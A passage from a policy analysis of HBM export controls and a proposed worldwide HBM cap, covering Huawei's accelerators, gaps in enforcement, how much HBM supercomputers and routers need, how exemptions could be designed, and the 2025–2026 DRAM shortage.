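The 950PR's type of memory is also uncertain. Huawei calls it a proprietary kind of HBM and doesn't say who makes it, and Tom's Hardware counts it as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, because the memory in what appears to be a picture of the chip is too far from the processor for HBM, and because CXMT made hardly any HBM when production began. Either about 21 ordinary LPDDR5X packages or four stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, could provide the chip's bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second. But the four stacks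 would have to hold 32 GB each to match the chip's 128 GB, twice as much as the stockpiled stacks hold, so Epoch AI's explanation seems more likely.

### Whether HBM or logic was the tighter limit

HBM limited how many accelerators Huawei could make. Most of its earlier processor dies came from TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million for Huawei in breach of export controls. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, then expanded enough to replace TSMC. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascend accelerators in 2025 with enough HBM, so the shortage cut production by about 31%. For 2026, they estimate that SMIC could supply dies for over 5 million 910Cs, but that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 300,000. The 5 million is a theoretical maximum, reached only if all the available advanced logic goes into accelerators.

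In trade talks in 2025, China's negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. The negotiators seem to have agreed that HBM was the bottleneck.

Prices also suggest that memory was much scarcer than logic. Huawei uses the same processor dies in the 950PR and the 950DT, but the 950DT's HBM has 2.5 times the bandwidth. The Standard reports that by September 2026 a 950PR card cost just over 80,000 yuan, while Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT. The 950DT wasn't yet on general sale, and part of the threefold difference may be a premium for a new product.

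Logic did more to limit each chip's performance. American controls keep China from buying EUV machines, so SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does for Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 will provide as much arithmetic as 23 million H100s, and that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will provide as much as 880,000 H100s. By these estimates, Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each does between six and seven times as much arithmetic. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, it would still have only about 15% of Nvidia's computing power.

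So extra HBM, but not extra SMIC wafers, would have let Huawei build more accelerators in 2025 and 2026, though access to TSMC's best processes would have made each one much faster. Epoch AI expects the balance between memory and processing power to shift by 2028. Nvidia's usable HBM would go from 73 times what Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026 to 11 times, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. This forecast depends on CXMT raising its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, which looks ambitious given its yields.

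### Which ways round the restriction Huawei used

Huawei relied heavily on memory other than HBM. Its 950PR is a chip for prefill, and it keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode and training. The arithmetic described earlier predicts this division. Nvidia reportedly went back to HBM for its own prefill chip, but Huawei couldn't buy enough HBM, so it built the 950PR with slower memory and sold it in large numbers.

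The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth. In the earlier decode example, where the chip reads 40 GB for each step, a 950PR could do at most 40 steps per second, a 910C 80, a 950DT 100 and Nvidia's B300 200.

Chinese buyers also get less performance for their money. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, which would have given it the same bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. Its price has since been reported as 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). At that price, it gives about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300 and less than a sixth as much arithmetic.

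The case tests alternatives to CoWoS only indirectly, because the HBM rule didn't stop anyone from packaging chips. But TSMC has not been allowed to make chips for Huawei since 2020, and Huawei still had about 800,000 accelerators packaged in 2025. This supports the view that companies can replace CoWoS more easily than HBM, although with lower yields. If Epoch AI's figure of 80% is right, Huawei loses one package in five, along with the HBM inside it, while TSMC claims to lose fewer than one in fifty.

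Leaner algorithms also helped, as MiniMax's M4 and DeepSeek's shrinking caches show, but Chinese developers still needed foreign hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Epoch AI attributes the failure to Huawei's immature software, so it is weak evidence about memory.

Huawei also makes up for slow processors by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs. Adding chips doesn't ease a shortage of HBM, because each one needs its own memory.

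In 2025, however, the stockpile mattered more than any of these methods. Huawei did not have to depend on substitutes for a large part of its production until a year after the rule took effect.

### Gaps in enforcement

Apart from the month's delay, the main gap was in the controls on tools. The December 2024 rule restricted equipment for making HBM but exempted companies in Japan and the Netherlands, on the understanding that their governments would apply similar controls. Patel and colleagues found that those controls often came six months late or never. BIS also added 140 companies to its Entity List, so that sales to them require a licence, but it left out CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. According to one analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT had collected enough equipment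 to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

A second gap opened when Washington allowed sales of the H200. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, at 141 GB each, contained about 85 million GB of HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 2026 accelerators contain only 23 million GB of Chinese HBM. The H200s would also provide as much arithmetic as 600,000 H100s, about two-thirds of Huawei's output that year. A country that can't buy HBM stacks gains a great deal if it can buy finished accelerators, so a restriction on HBM needs a matching limit on the chips that contain it.

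According to CSIS, BIS had only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. An agency that small depends on sellers to help enforce the controls by checking their own customers, and sellers who can charge several times the normal price have a reason not to check carefully.

### Phones, PCs, servers and supercomputers

The HBM rule has had no visible direct effect on Chinese phones, PCs or ordinary servers, and CXMT's business in the memory they use is growing rapidly. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than eight times as high as a year earlier. The company sells DDR5 for PCs and servers, and says it is mass-producing LPDDR6, the newest phone memory, for Xiaomi.

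During the boom, CXMT's customers paid far more for memory than it cost to make. The company's gross margin was almost 85% in the first half of the year. But memory prices rose worldwide in 2026 as AI companies bought more memory, so the HBM rule can't be the main cause of the high prices.

The rule could still harm general computing in China indirectly, in two ways. First, CXMT uses DRAM wafers for HBM that could have become ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM will take 8.6% of CXMT's wafer capacity in 2026 and 20% in 2028. Because its yields are low, CXMT needs more wafers to replace a foreign stack than SK Hynix or Samsung would have needed to make it. CXMT is building enough new factories to double its total capacity, so its output of ordinary memory should still grow, though by less than it would without HBM.

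The other is Huawei's use of slower memory. If the 950PR uses something like LPDDR, 750,000 chips with 128 GB each would take 96 million GB. That would supply 8 million phones with 12 GB each, but it is only about 0.6% of the world's expected LPDDR supply in 2027, so phone makers would hardly be affected. The earlier estimate of substitution under a worldwide cap that halved AI's HBM was 3.1 to 6.1 billion GB, or 32 to 64 times as much.

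Huawei's chips also allow a direct comparison between the HBM rule and limits on lithography, because SMIC makes both its phone processors and its Ascend accelerators. The ban on EUV machines holds back both. To fit more transistors on its phone chips without EUV, Huawei has begun to stack layers of logic, and it doesn't expect to do so in an Ascend until 2030. The HBM rule restricts only the Ascend. If anything, it has left more of SMIC's capacity for phones, since SMIC can make more accelerator dies than Huawei has memory for. This is the best evidence from China that a restriction on HBM is narrower than one on lithography.

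By contrast, the foundry rule of January 2025 disrupted shipments of chips for phones and cars. Counting all the harm that American controls did to Chinese consumer electronics would therefore overstate the harm from the HBM rule.

Chinese supercomputers are the most likely exception. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* describes two Chinese machines from 2021, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, that reached exascale (a billion billion operations per second) with 14 nm processors and apparently with ordinary DDR4 memory. Hyperion Research, which tracks supercomputers, believed China had added one machine of this class in each of the next three years and would install three or four more in 2025 and 2026. The Next Platform thought those later machines were almost certainly meant to use HBM and the plan might have to change. This was a prediction made when the rule came out, not an observed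 loss. The two older machines show that China can build very large supercomputers without HBM, but not how much slower they are on simulations that need high bandwidth.

### Why a worldwide cap would work differently

The rule removed a buyer of HBM without reducing the supply. The Next Platform predicted at the time that the memory denied to China would go to Nvidia, AMD and other designers, and Epoch AI's figures for 2025, described earlier, are consistent with this. The case therefore provides no evidence about what would happen to AI worldwide if HBM production fell. It also doesn't show whether AI companies would then outbid makers of networking equipment and supercomputers for the remaining HBM, which was the main danger of a simple cap.

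A worldwide cap would be more effective than the denial to China in some ways. Samsung could fill China's stockpile in 2024 because it had HBM that Western customers didn't want. By the autumn of 2026, the HBM makers had reportedly sold out through 2027, so buyers warned of a cap would now find much less to hoard. Smuggling would be harder if the makers produced fewer stacks, because every diverted stack would have to come from a buyer with a quota. Under the denial, Chinese developers could also buy Nvidia chips or rent them abroad, and both would be harder if all accelerators became scarcer.

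Other differences would make a worldwide cap less effective. Huawei had to develop substitutes with SMIC's processors and CXMT's memory. Nvidia, Google and AMD would do the same work with far more money, using TSMC's processors and memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Their versions of the 950PR would probably be much better, and they would need much more LPDDR or GDDR. The very small effect on phones in China may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a worldwide cap.

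Other controls make it hard to say how much the HBM rule achieved alone. Restrictions on tools probably explain part of CXMT's delay, and restrictions on lithography explain most of each Ascend chip's weakness. Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports raised demand for Huawei's chips, which would have pushed up their prices even if HBM had been plentiful. The progress of Chinese AI models is an even less reliable measure of the rule's effect. The Indian Express cites a study that found signs that leading Chinese models had been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States never allowed China to buy.

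China's response also shows that the number of HBM makers can grow. If CXMT and XMC meet the forecasts for 2028, a cap that covered only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would miss enough HBM for about a million H100-equivalents a year. That is only about 1% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but it would be a larger share if the cap limited Nvidia's production. An agreement on HBM would therefore need China's participation, and would have to include factories that the export controls encouraged China to build.

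## Counting the cost to supercomputing and network equipment

Apart from AI companies, the main users of HBM are supercomputer centers and makers of large routers. They need little of it, but some would find it hard to replace. Supercomputers are also the hardest to exempt, because most new ones use the same kinds of accelerator that AI companies buy.

### Why simulations need bandwidth

To simulate the weather or the air flowing over a wing, a program divides space into millions of cells. At each time step it reads the pressure, temperature and speed in each cell and its neighbours, does a few calculations, and writes the new values. The cells rarely all fit in the processor's cache, so at the next step the program has to fetch them from memory again.

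*Early Performance Results on 4th Gen Intel(R) Xeon (R) Scalable Processors* (Shipman, Swaminarayan and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for xRAGE, a program that Los Alamos National Laboratory uses to simulate events such as asteroid impacts. Most of its routines do between 0.001 and 0.2 operations for each byte they fetch. In one typical run, 6% of the processor's instructions were floating-point arithmetic, while 56% were for finding and moving data.

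AMD's MI300A can do 61.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second and has 5.3 TB per second of memory bandwidth. By the roofline formula, a program that does 0.2 operations per byte can reach at most 1.06 trillion operations per second on this chip, less than 2% of its peak. Memory bandwidth sets that limit, so adding arithmetic units wouldn't make the program faster.

Other simulations depend more on arithmetic. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) plots 131 measurements from eleven scientific programs and benchmarks on recent AMD accelerators. Bandwidth limited most of them, but a smaller group came close to the chips' arithmetic limit. Supercomputer rankings don't show how often bandwidth is the limit, because they use the Linpack benchmark, which *Comparative evaluation of bandwidth-bound applications on the Intel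 Xeon CPU MAX Series* (2023) describes as a poor guide to the bandwidth that most real programs need.

### Machines built around HBM

Japan's Fugaku, which led those rankings in 2020 and 2021, has no accelerators. Each of its 158,976 Fujitsu A64FX processors is a CPU whose only main memory is 32 GB of HBM2, with about 1 TB per second of bandwidth. The A64FX has a total processing performance of about 216, far below the American threshold of 4,800 for the most restricted chips. A cap on HBM would therefore affect the A64FX even though a limit on finished accelerators would not.

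Intel's Xeon Max adds 64 GB of HBM to an ordinary server processor. Each node of the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory has two of these CPUs and six Intel GPUs, which also have HBM. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulates nuclear weapons, among other things. It uses the MI300A, which combines CPU and GPU dies with eight stacks of HBM3.

| Machine | Chips with HBM | Total HBM (million GB) | Share of 2026 world output |
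|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 158,976 CPUs with 32 GB each | 5.1 | 0.14% |
| Aurora | CPUs with 64 GB, GPUs with 128 GB | 9.5 | 0.25% |
| El Capitan | 46,080 MI300As with 128 GB each | 5.9 | 0.16% |

*Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (Ibeid, Narayana and colleagues, 2025) gives the total for Aurora, and LLNL gives the number of chips in El Capitan. The figure for world output is 30 billion gigabits (3.75 billion GB), which TrendForce forecast as a minimum for 2026 in *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025).

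Private companies also use HBM for simulation. Microsoft rents out a virtual machine, HBv5, whose four custom AMD EPYC server processors together provide nearly 7 TB per second of memory bandwidth. It recommends the machine for aircraft and car design, weather modelling and molecular dynamics. Lockwood's *Azure HBv5* lists 400–450 GiB of HBM3 per server and no ordinary DRAM. According to Tom's Hardware, the processors fit the same socket as AMD's MI300X AI accelerator.

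### The same processor with and without HBM

Intel's server processors allow an unusually clean comparison because the same cores can run on either HBM or DDR5 memory. Shipman and colleagues compared early versions of the chip with each. Ibeid and colleagues, most of whom work for Intel, later ran programs on finished Xeon Max chips with the data in one memory or the other. Measured bandwidth for one processor was up to 840 GB per second with HBM and 245 with DDR5.

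| Program | Speed with HBM, where DDR5 = 1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, 3 million cells | 1.29 | Shipman and colleagues |
| Asteroid impact, 16 million cells | 2.14 | Shipman and colleagues |
| Shock wave in a tube, six versions | 1.47–2.16 | Shipman and colleagues |
| Formation of galaxies, the parts that need most bandwidth | 1.5–2 | Ibeid and colleagues |
| Electrons in a crystal, CPUs only | 1.29 (HBM as a cache for DDR5) | Ibeid and colleagues |
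| Searching a very large graph | about 1.1 | Ibeid and colleagues |

None of the programs sped up as much as the bandwidth did, because each spends part of its time on other things. If a fraction f of the running time with DDR5 depends on bandwidth, and HBM has r times the bandwidth, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ r)

In the mode that Aurora uses, r is about 2.9. A program that runs twice as fast with HBM must then spend about three-quarters of its time waiting for memory, while the graph search spends about a seventh.

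HBM can even be a disadvantage. It responds to a single request more slowly than DDR5 (in one mode, 121 nanoseconds compared with 96 for DDR5). When Ibeid and colleagues split the crystal simulation between CPUs and GPUs, the simulation made many small transfers and ran better on DDR5 alone than with HBM as a cache.

So a supercomputer made of CPUs could lose its HBM and still do the same work with up to about twice as many processors. New CPUs reduce the number of extra processors needed. AMD says its Venice server processor has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second with ordinary DRAM, more than a Xeon Max's theoretical 1.43 TB per second with HBM. However, Venice uses CoWoS, so a packaging rule defined by the interposer would restrict one of the best replacements for HBM in scientific computing.

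Another option is to stack extra cache, made of SRAM, on a server processor. Microsoft reports that this made OpenFOAM, a popular fluid-flow program, up to 1.49 times as fast in the company's own tests. The extra cache helps most when each core's share of the problem is small enough to stay in it.

GPU-based machines would lose much more. El Capitan has a combined memory bandwidth of about 244,000 TB per second. Matching that would take about 153,000 Venice processors, nearly as many processors as Fugaku has. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion, excluding DRAM. El Capitan's whole contract was reported at about $600 million.

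### Routers that store packets

When more packets arrive at a router than an outgoing link can carry, the router has to store some until the link is free. The senders keep sending at full speed until a signal of the congestion has travelled to the far end of the connection and back, which can take 100 milliseconds between continents.

A router chip that handles 12.8 terabits (1.6 TB) per second would need 160 GB of memory to store everything that arrives in 100 milliseconds. But the peaks and lulls of separate connections partly cancel out, so engineers often divide this amount by the square root of the number of connections. With 10,000 connections, the chip needs 1.6 GB, which is still far more than the roughly 100 MB of SRAM that fits on such a chip but well within the 8 GB that a couple of small HBM stacks can hold.

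The memory must also be fast, because the router writes each stored packet and later reads it back. Storing all the traffic would take 3.2 TB per second of memory bandwidth, or as much as 63 DDR5 modules provide. Designers reduce the bandwidth needed by keeping packets in SRAM and moving them to HBM only when a queue gets too long. Broadcom's Jericho chips, Cisco's Silicon One routing chips and Juniper's Express chips combine SRAM with HBM in roughly this way.

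Inside a data center, a signal makes the round trip in around 10 microseconds, and 16 MB can arrive in that time. Switches there can work with SRAM alone, and most do.

Router makers could also go back to graphics memory, which early Jericho chips used. If a quarter of the traffic needed storing, seven GDDR7 chips would be fast enough. This makes HBM easier to replace in a router than in a GPU. But the circuits that connect to the memory are part of the processor die, so a company would have to redesign the chip and test it with its customers, which would probably take two years or more. A cap that gave notice, or exempted existing router designs, would avoid most of the harm.

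Some of these routers now serve AI. Broadcom introduced Jericho3-AI in 2023 for clusters of up to 32,000 GPUs. Its Jericho4 and Cisco's P200, both from 2025, can link distant data centers for a single training run. No company publishes the share of its router chips that go to AI clusters, and the same chip can carry video calls in one network and training data in another.

An exemption for routers could reasonably ignore this difference. A million router chips with 8 GB each would need 8 million GB, about 0.2% of the year's HBM, and a router can't train a model. The greater risk, described earlier, is that a company diverts the memory to accelerators.

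Network equipment makers already have trouble getting memory other than high-bandwidth memory. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) attributes longer waits and higher costs to AI demand.

### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after buying it. AMD and Intel have sold versions with HBM, typically 8 to 32 GB, for network testing, radar and financial trading. Many FPGAs don't use HBM, and the American company Achronix uses GDDR6 in its fast models.

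Few FPGAs use HBM, but the equipment built around them can stay in production for ten years or more, and its makers may need the same generation of HBM throughout. If a cap led memory makers to drop old generations for more profitable ones, a quota for FPGAs would be of little use. The exemption would have to guarantee that at least one memory maker keeps producing the generation these FPGAs need.

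### How large an exemption would have to be

El Capitan's HBM is about 0.16% of a year's world output, as the table of machines shows. LLNL's *Reference Systems* and Lockwood's *El Capitan* both give a slightly lower count of 44,544 chips, which would reduce its total HBM to 5.7 million GB.

El Capitan's share of the HBM market by value depends on the assumed price per GB. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an Nvidia H200 cost $3,480. If HBM makes up 52–63% of that, as it does for AI chips on average, the H200's 141 GB cost $13–16 per GB. At $15 per GB, El Capitan's memory would cost $88 million, or 0.25% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025.

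The result is similar when measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips it tracks have shipped with a total of 68–75 million TB per second, about 300 times El Capitan's bandwidth.

An allowance of 1% of normal output, 37.5 million GB, would therefore cover six new El Capitans every year. If a government halved production, those six machines would use 2% of what was left. But the next machines will need more memory. AMD's MI430X, a scientific computing chip due in 2027, has 432 GB of HBM4. A machine with as many MI430Xs as El Capitan has MI300As would need 20 million GB, so the 1% allowance wouldn't quite cover two a year. Weather services, universities and companies that rent simulation time would also need HBM. An allowance of around 3% seems more realistic.

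Three percent of normal high-bandwidth memory output would equip 1.4 million H100s at 80 GB each, so it would be a large loophole if the buyers used it for AI.

### Checking what an exempt machine does

Even one supercomputer can train a large model. LLNL gives El Capitan's peak for 16-bit arithmetic as 18,248 petaflops. If a training program used 40% of that, in about 38 hours the machine would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs.

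The simplest exemption would be for certain buyers, such as national laboratories, weather services and universities. There are few large ones, and their budgets are mostly public, but many also develop AI. The US Department of Energy, which owns El Capitan and Aurora, runs the Genesis Mission to apply AI to science. Cloud companies are even harder to classify. Microsoft, for example, rents out HBv5 servers for simulation and also trains AI models. An exemption by buyer would either exclude the customers who rent those servers or give HBM to one of the largest AI companies.

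An exemption by site would depend on how a particular machine is used. The operator would declare how many chips it has, keep records of every job, and let inspectors compare those records with the machine's power use and network traffic. Supercomputer centers already use scheduling software that logs their jobs. A scientist could label a training run as a simulation, but a job that occupied most of the machine for days would be easy to select for inspection.

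Inspecting logs would work badly for the machines that governments care about most. El Capitan is in a secure facility, and the United States is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read the logs of its nuclear weapons simulations. A treaty could instead count secret supercomputers against their owner's AI allowance, as if they did nothing but train models. The owner could then keep inspectors out, but would be allowed fewer accelerators elsewhere.

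The third possibility is to exempt chips with strong 64-bit arithmetic. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps, while AI models work well with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) lists no 64-bit rate for two AI accelerators, Intel's Gaudi 3 and Huawei's Ascend 910A.

But the same list gives 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H100, and AI companies trained many of their models on H100s. A rule that exempted every chip above 30 trillion would also exempt Nvidia's B200 and Rubin. Requiring a minimum ratio of 64-bit to 16-bit speed would be stricter. The A64FX does about a quarter as many 64-bit operations as 16-bit ones, compared with 3% for the H100. However, the ratio is only 6% for AMD's MI300X, a close relative of the chip in El Capitan, so a minimum high enough to deny AI chips the exemption could deny it to modern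 science chips too.

The existing American measure, total processing performance, multiplies speed by bit length, so the MI300A's 122.6 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second give it a score of 7,846. It would exceed the threshold of 4,800 even if it had no low-precision arithmetic. A regulator would need separate limits for 64-bit and low-precision speed.

Chipmakers could sell versions for scientific computing with the low-precision units permanently disabled, but this would restrict training far more than the use of finished models. An MI300A restricted to 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic would do 122.6 trillion operations per second, an eighth of what an H100 does at 16 bits, which would make it a poor chip for training. It would keep the memory bandwidth that decode depends on, however. By the roofline formula, it could serve about 23 users at once from 16-bit weights before arithmetic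 became the limit.

Exempting hardware by its chip features works best for the easy cases, which are CPUs, routers and FPGAs with HBM. These could be exempted automatically if their low-precision speed is below a set limit, with a check on where the memory ends up. Accelerators for science should need approval for each site, within a fixed quota. Since a handful of large machines would use most of that quota, inspectors would have few sites to visit.

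### Whether limiting AI would help science

Supercomputing would arguably gain from restraint on AI, because AI demand already harms it, for example by raising memory prices. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that HBM contract prices will rise several-fold in 2027. If they tripled from $15 per GB, the memory for another El Capitan would cost $265 million instead of $88 million.

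The other harm is the decline of 64-bit arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that Nvidia has given it lower priority while speeding up the formats that AI uses. The table combines figures from LLNL and from Świrydowicz and colleagues with published bandwidths. The last column gives each chip's roofline threshold.

| Chip | 64-bit operations per second (trillions) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Threshold (operations per byte) |
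|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300A | 61.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | about 8 | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 22 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 23.3 | 0.21 |

On a chip with a low threshold, programs that used to be limited by memory become limited by arithmetic. Świrydowicz and colleagues project that this would happen in about 50 of their 131 measurements on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. The researchers all work for AMD, which sells the MI430X as the answer to this problem, but their projection is worse for AMD's own MI455X than for Rubin.

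The B300, for example, has better memory than the older B200 but runs a calculation for correcting a telescope's optics much more slowly, according to *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026). Programs like xRAGE would be less affected, since many of their routines do fewer than 0.16 operations per byte.

Nvidia's answer is to emulate 64-bit arithmetic. In the Ozaki method, software splits a table of 64-bit numbers into several tables of low-precision numbers, multiplies those on the units built for AI, and combines the results. Matsuoka argues in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) that hardware for 64-bit arithmetic is no longer essential, and notes that the AI units otherwise sit idle during a simulation. New supercomputers based on Rubin will rely on emulation for their fastest 64-bit matrix calculations.

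Emulating 64-bit arithmetic works well for large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured speeds up to 4.9 times the B200's native 64-bit rate, with similar accuracy in most tests. But ten of their eleven programs spend little of their time multiplying large matrices, so emulation wouldn't help them much. Emulation also needs more memory. Multiplying two 40,960 × 40,960 matrices took 100–120 GB with emulation, compared with about 37.5 GB natively. If a cap on HBM led designers to put less memory on each chip, emulation would become less useful at the same time as scientists came to depend on it.

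A limit on finished AI accelerators would free HBM stacks that supercomputer centers could buy for less. A cap on HBM production would instead leave science worse off, unless the quota reserved for science came at a regulated price.

Lower AI demand could also slow the development of technology that science relies on. AI companies pay for most of the development of new HBM, and the chips in El Capitan and HBv5 share much of their design with an AI accelerator. A government can pay for its own HBM processor, as Japan did for Fugaku, but few could afford to do so for every generation.

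A cap on HBM would not by itself bring back 64-bit arithmetic either. If AI companies could get only a limited number of HBM stacks, they would want the fastest possible AI processor next to each one, so designers would have even more reason to remove the 64-bit units that scientists need. Exempting chips with strong 64-bit arithmetic would give designers a reason to keep those units. The exemption would need a quota, though, because AI companies would pay for 64-bit units they didn't use if that got them more HBM.

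## Effects on the supply of ordinary memory

Supercomputers and routers need little HBM, but every phone, PC and server needs DRAM, and most of the world's DRAM comes from the three companies that make HBM. These companies make both in the same factories, and each gigabyte of HBM uses wafers that could have produced three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory. A cap on HBM might therefore benefit general computing by leaving phone and PC makers with more memory than they can get now, provided that memory makers convert the spare capacity to ordinary DRAM and AI companies don't buy all the extra memory.

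### Why HBM takes up so many wafers

Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, a "trade ratio" of 3 to 1. Micron adds that the ratio rises with each generation of HBM. TechInsights (2026) puts the ratio at roughly 3–4 to 1.

Most of the difference comes from HBM's larger dies, which need room for the vertical wires. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) report in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that SK Hynix fits 0.16 gigabits into each square millimetre of its HBM3, compared with 0.296 for its DDR4, so the same data takes up 1.85 times the area. A memory maker that produces the base die on its own lines, as Micron does, must also make one extra die for each stack of eight memory dies.

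Stacking also wastes dies, because one bad bond can make all the good dies in a stack unusable. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-die stacks work. Together these factors give a ratio of 1.85 × 1.125 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.3. To reach 3, HBM dies would also have to work only about three-quarters as often as DDR5 dies when they come off the wafer. That is plausible, since Patel and colleagues think HBM makers lose more to bad dies than to bad stacks. The density figures are for older products, so this breakdown is only approximate.

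HBM makes up 11% of DRAM bits, according to *Five Fun HBM Facts* by the independent analyst mkwsemiconductors. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, it would take 27% of DRAM wafers. If it needs four times as much, it would take 33%.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The Turkish report *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, from Sözcü, gives the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip as about $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. A laptop with 16 GB of memory needs eight such chips, so its memory cost rose from about $70 to $384.

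The table shows how much contract prices rose each quarter, according to TrendForce. The figures come from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* and 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. The figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 may include HBM.

| Quarter | Rise in DRAM contract prices over the previous quarter |
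|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% (forecast) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) |

The DRAM industry's quarterly revenue grew from $41 billion to $193 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Micron expected shipments to grow by only about 20% in 2026, so most of the increase came from higher prices.

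CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes the effects on other industries. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15–20%, Apple raised prices in June, and Ericsson reported higher costs for mobile base stations. Carmakers have a particular problem because they take a long time to approve parts from a new supplier. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that smartphone production keeps shrinking as memory gets more expensive, and that PC makers are putting smaller drives in their mainstream models.

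Memory makers expect the shortage to last. A Micron executive said in November 2026 that buyers were getting about half of the DRAM they asked for and supply would be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

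However, these companies benefit when customers fear a long shortage, and customers often ask for more than they need. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) describes widespread double and triple ordering during the pandemic. TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Tom's Hardware).

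### How much of the shortage HBM caused

The timing suggests that demand for ordinary server memory raised prices more than HBM did, although CSIS mainly blames HBM. In October 2025, as prices began to climb, Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reported that TrendForce expected HBM prices to fall in 2026 because buyers had healthy stocks of HBM3E and its makers were competing harder. TrendForce expected DDR5 prices to keep rising because cloud companies were buying more memory for their servers. It later said the same companies' orders for ordinary server modules were the main cause of the price rises in the third quarter of 2026.

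CSIS cites estimates that data centers will use 50–70% of the memory chips made in 2026. If that share refers to DRAM bits, HBM is 11% of DRAM bits, and the trade ratio is 3, the wafers divide roughly as follows.

| Use | Share of DRAM bits | Share of DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 11% | 27% |
| Other memory in data centers | 39–59% | 32–48% |
| Phones, PCs, cars and everything else | 30–50% | 25–41% |

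Data centers probably use more wafers for ordinary memory than for HBM, although some of their servers are not used for AI. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites reports that OpenAI alone secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output.

AI also creates demand for flash memory, which HBM can't replace. TrendForce expects data centers' demand for flash-based solid-state drives to grow by more than 80% in 2026. HBM affects the flash supply only indirectly, by competing for factory space. On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron said that the industry was moving cleanroom space from flash to DRAM, and DIGITIMES reported that Samsung was considering a similar shift at factories that make both.

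HBM made the memory shortage worse by using wafers that could have made memory for everyone else, but a cap on HBM would leave AI companies' large orders for DDR5, LPDDR and flash in place.

### How much memory a cap could free

TrendForce forecast that at least 3.75 billion GB of HBM would be produced in 2026. If a government halved that amount, and each GB of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as 3 to 4 GB of DDR5, the spare wafers could produce 5.6 to 7.5 billion GB of DDR5, enough for at least 350 million laptops with 16 GB each. If HBM is 11% of DRAM bits, this would increase the supply of ordinary memory by 19–25%. That is about as much as the industry normally adds in a year, though it wouldn't satisfy buyers who really need twice what they are getting.

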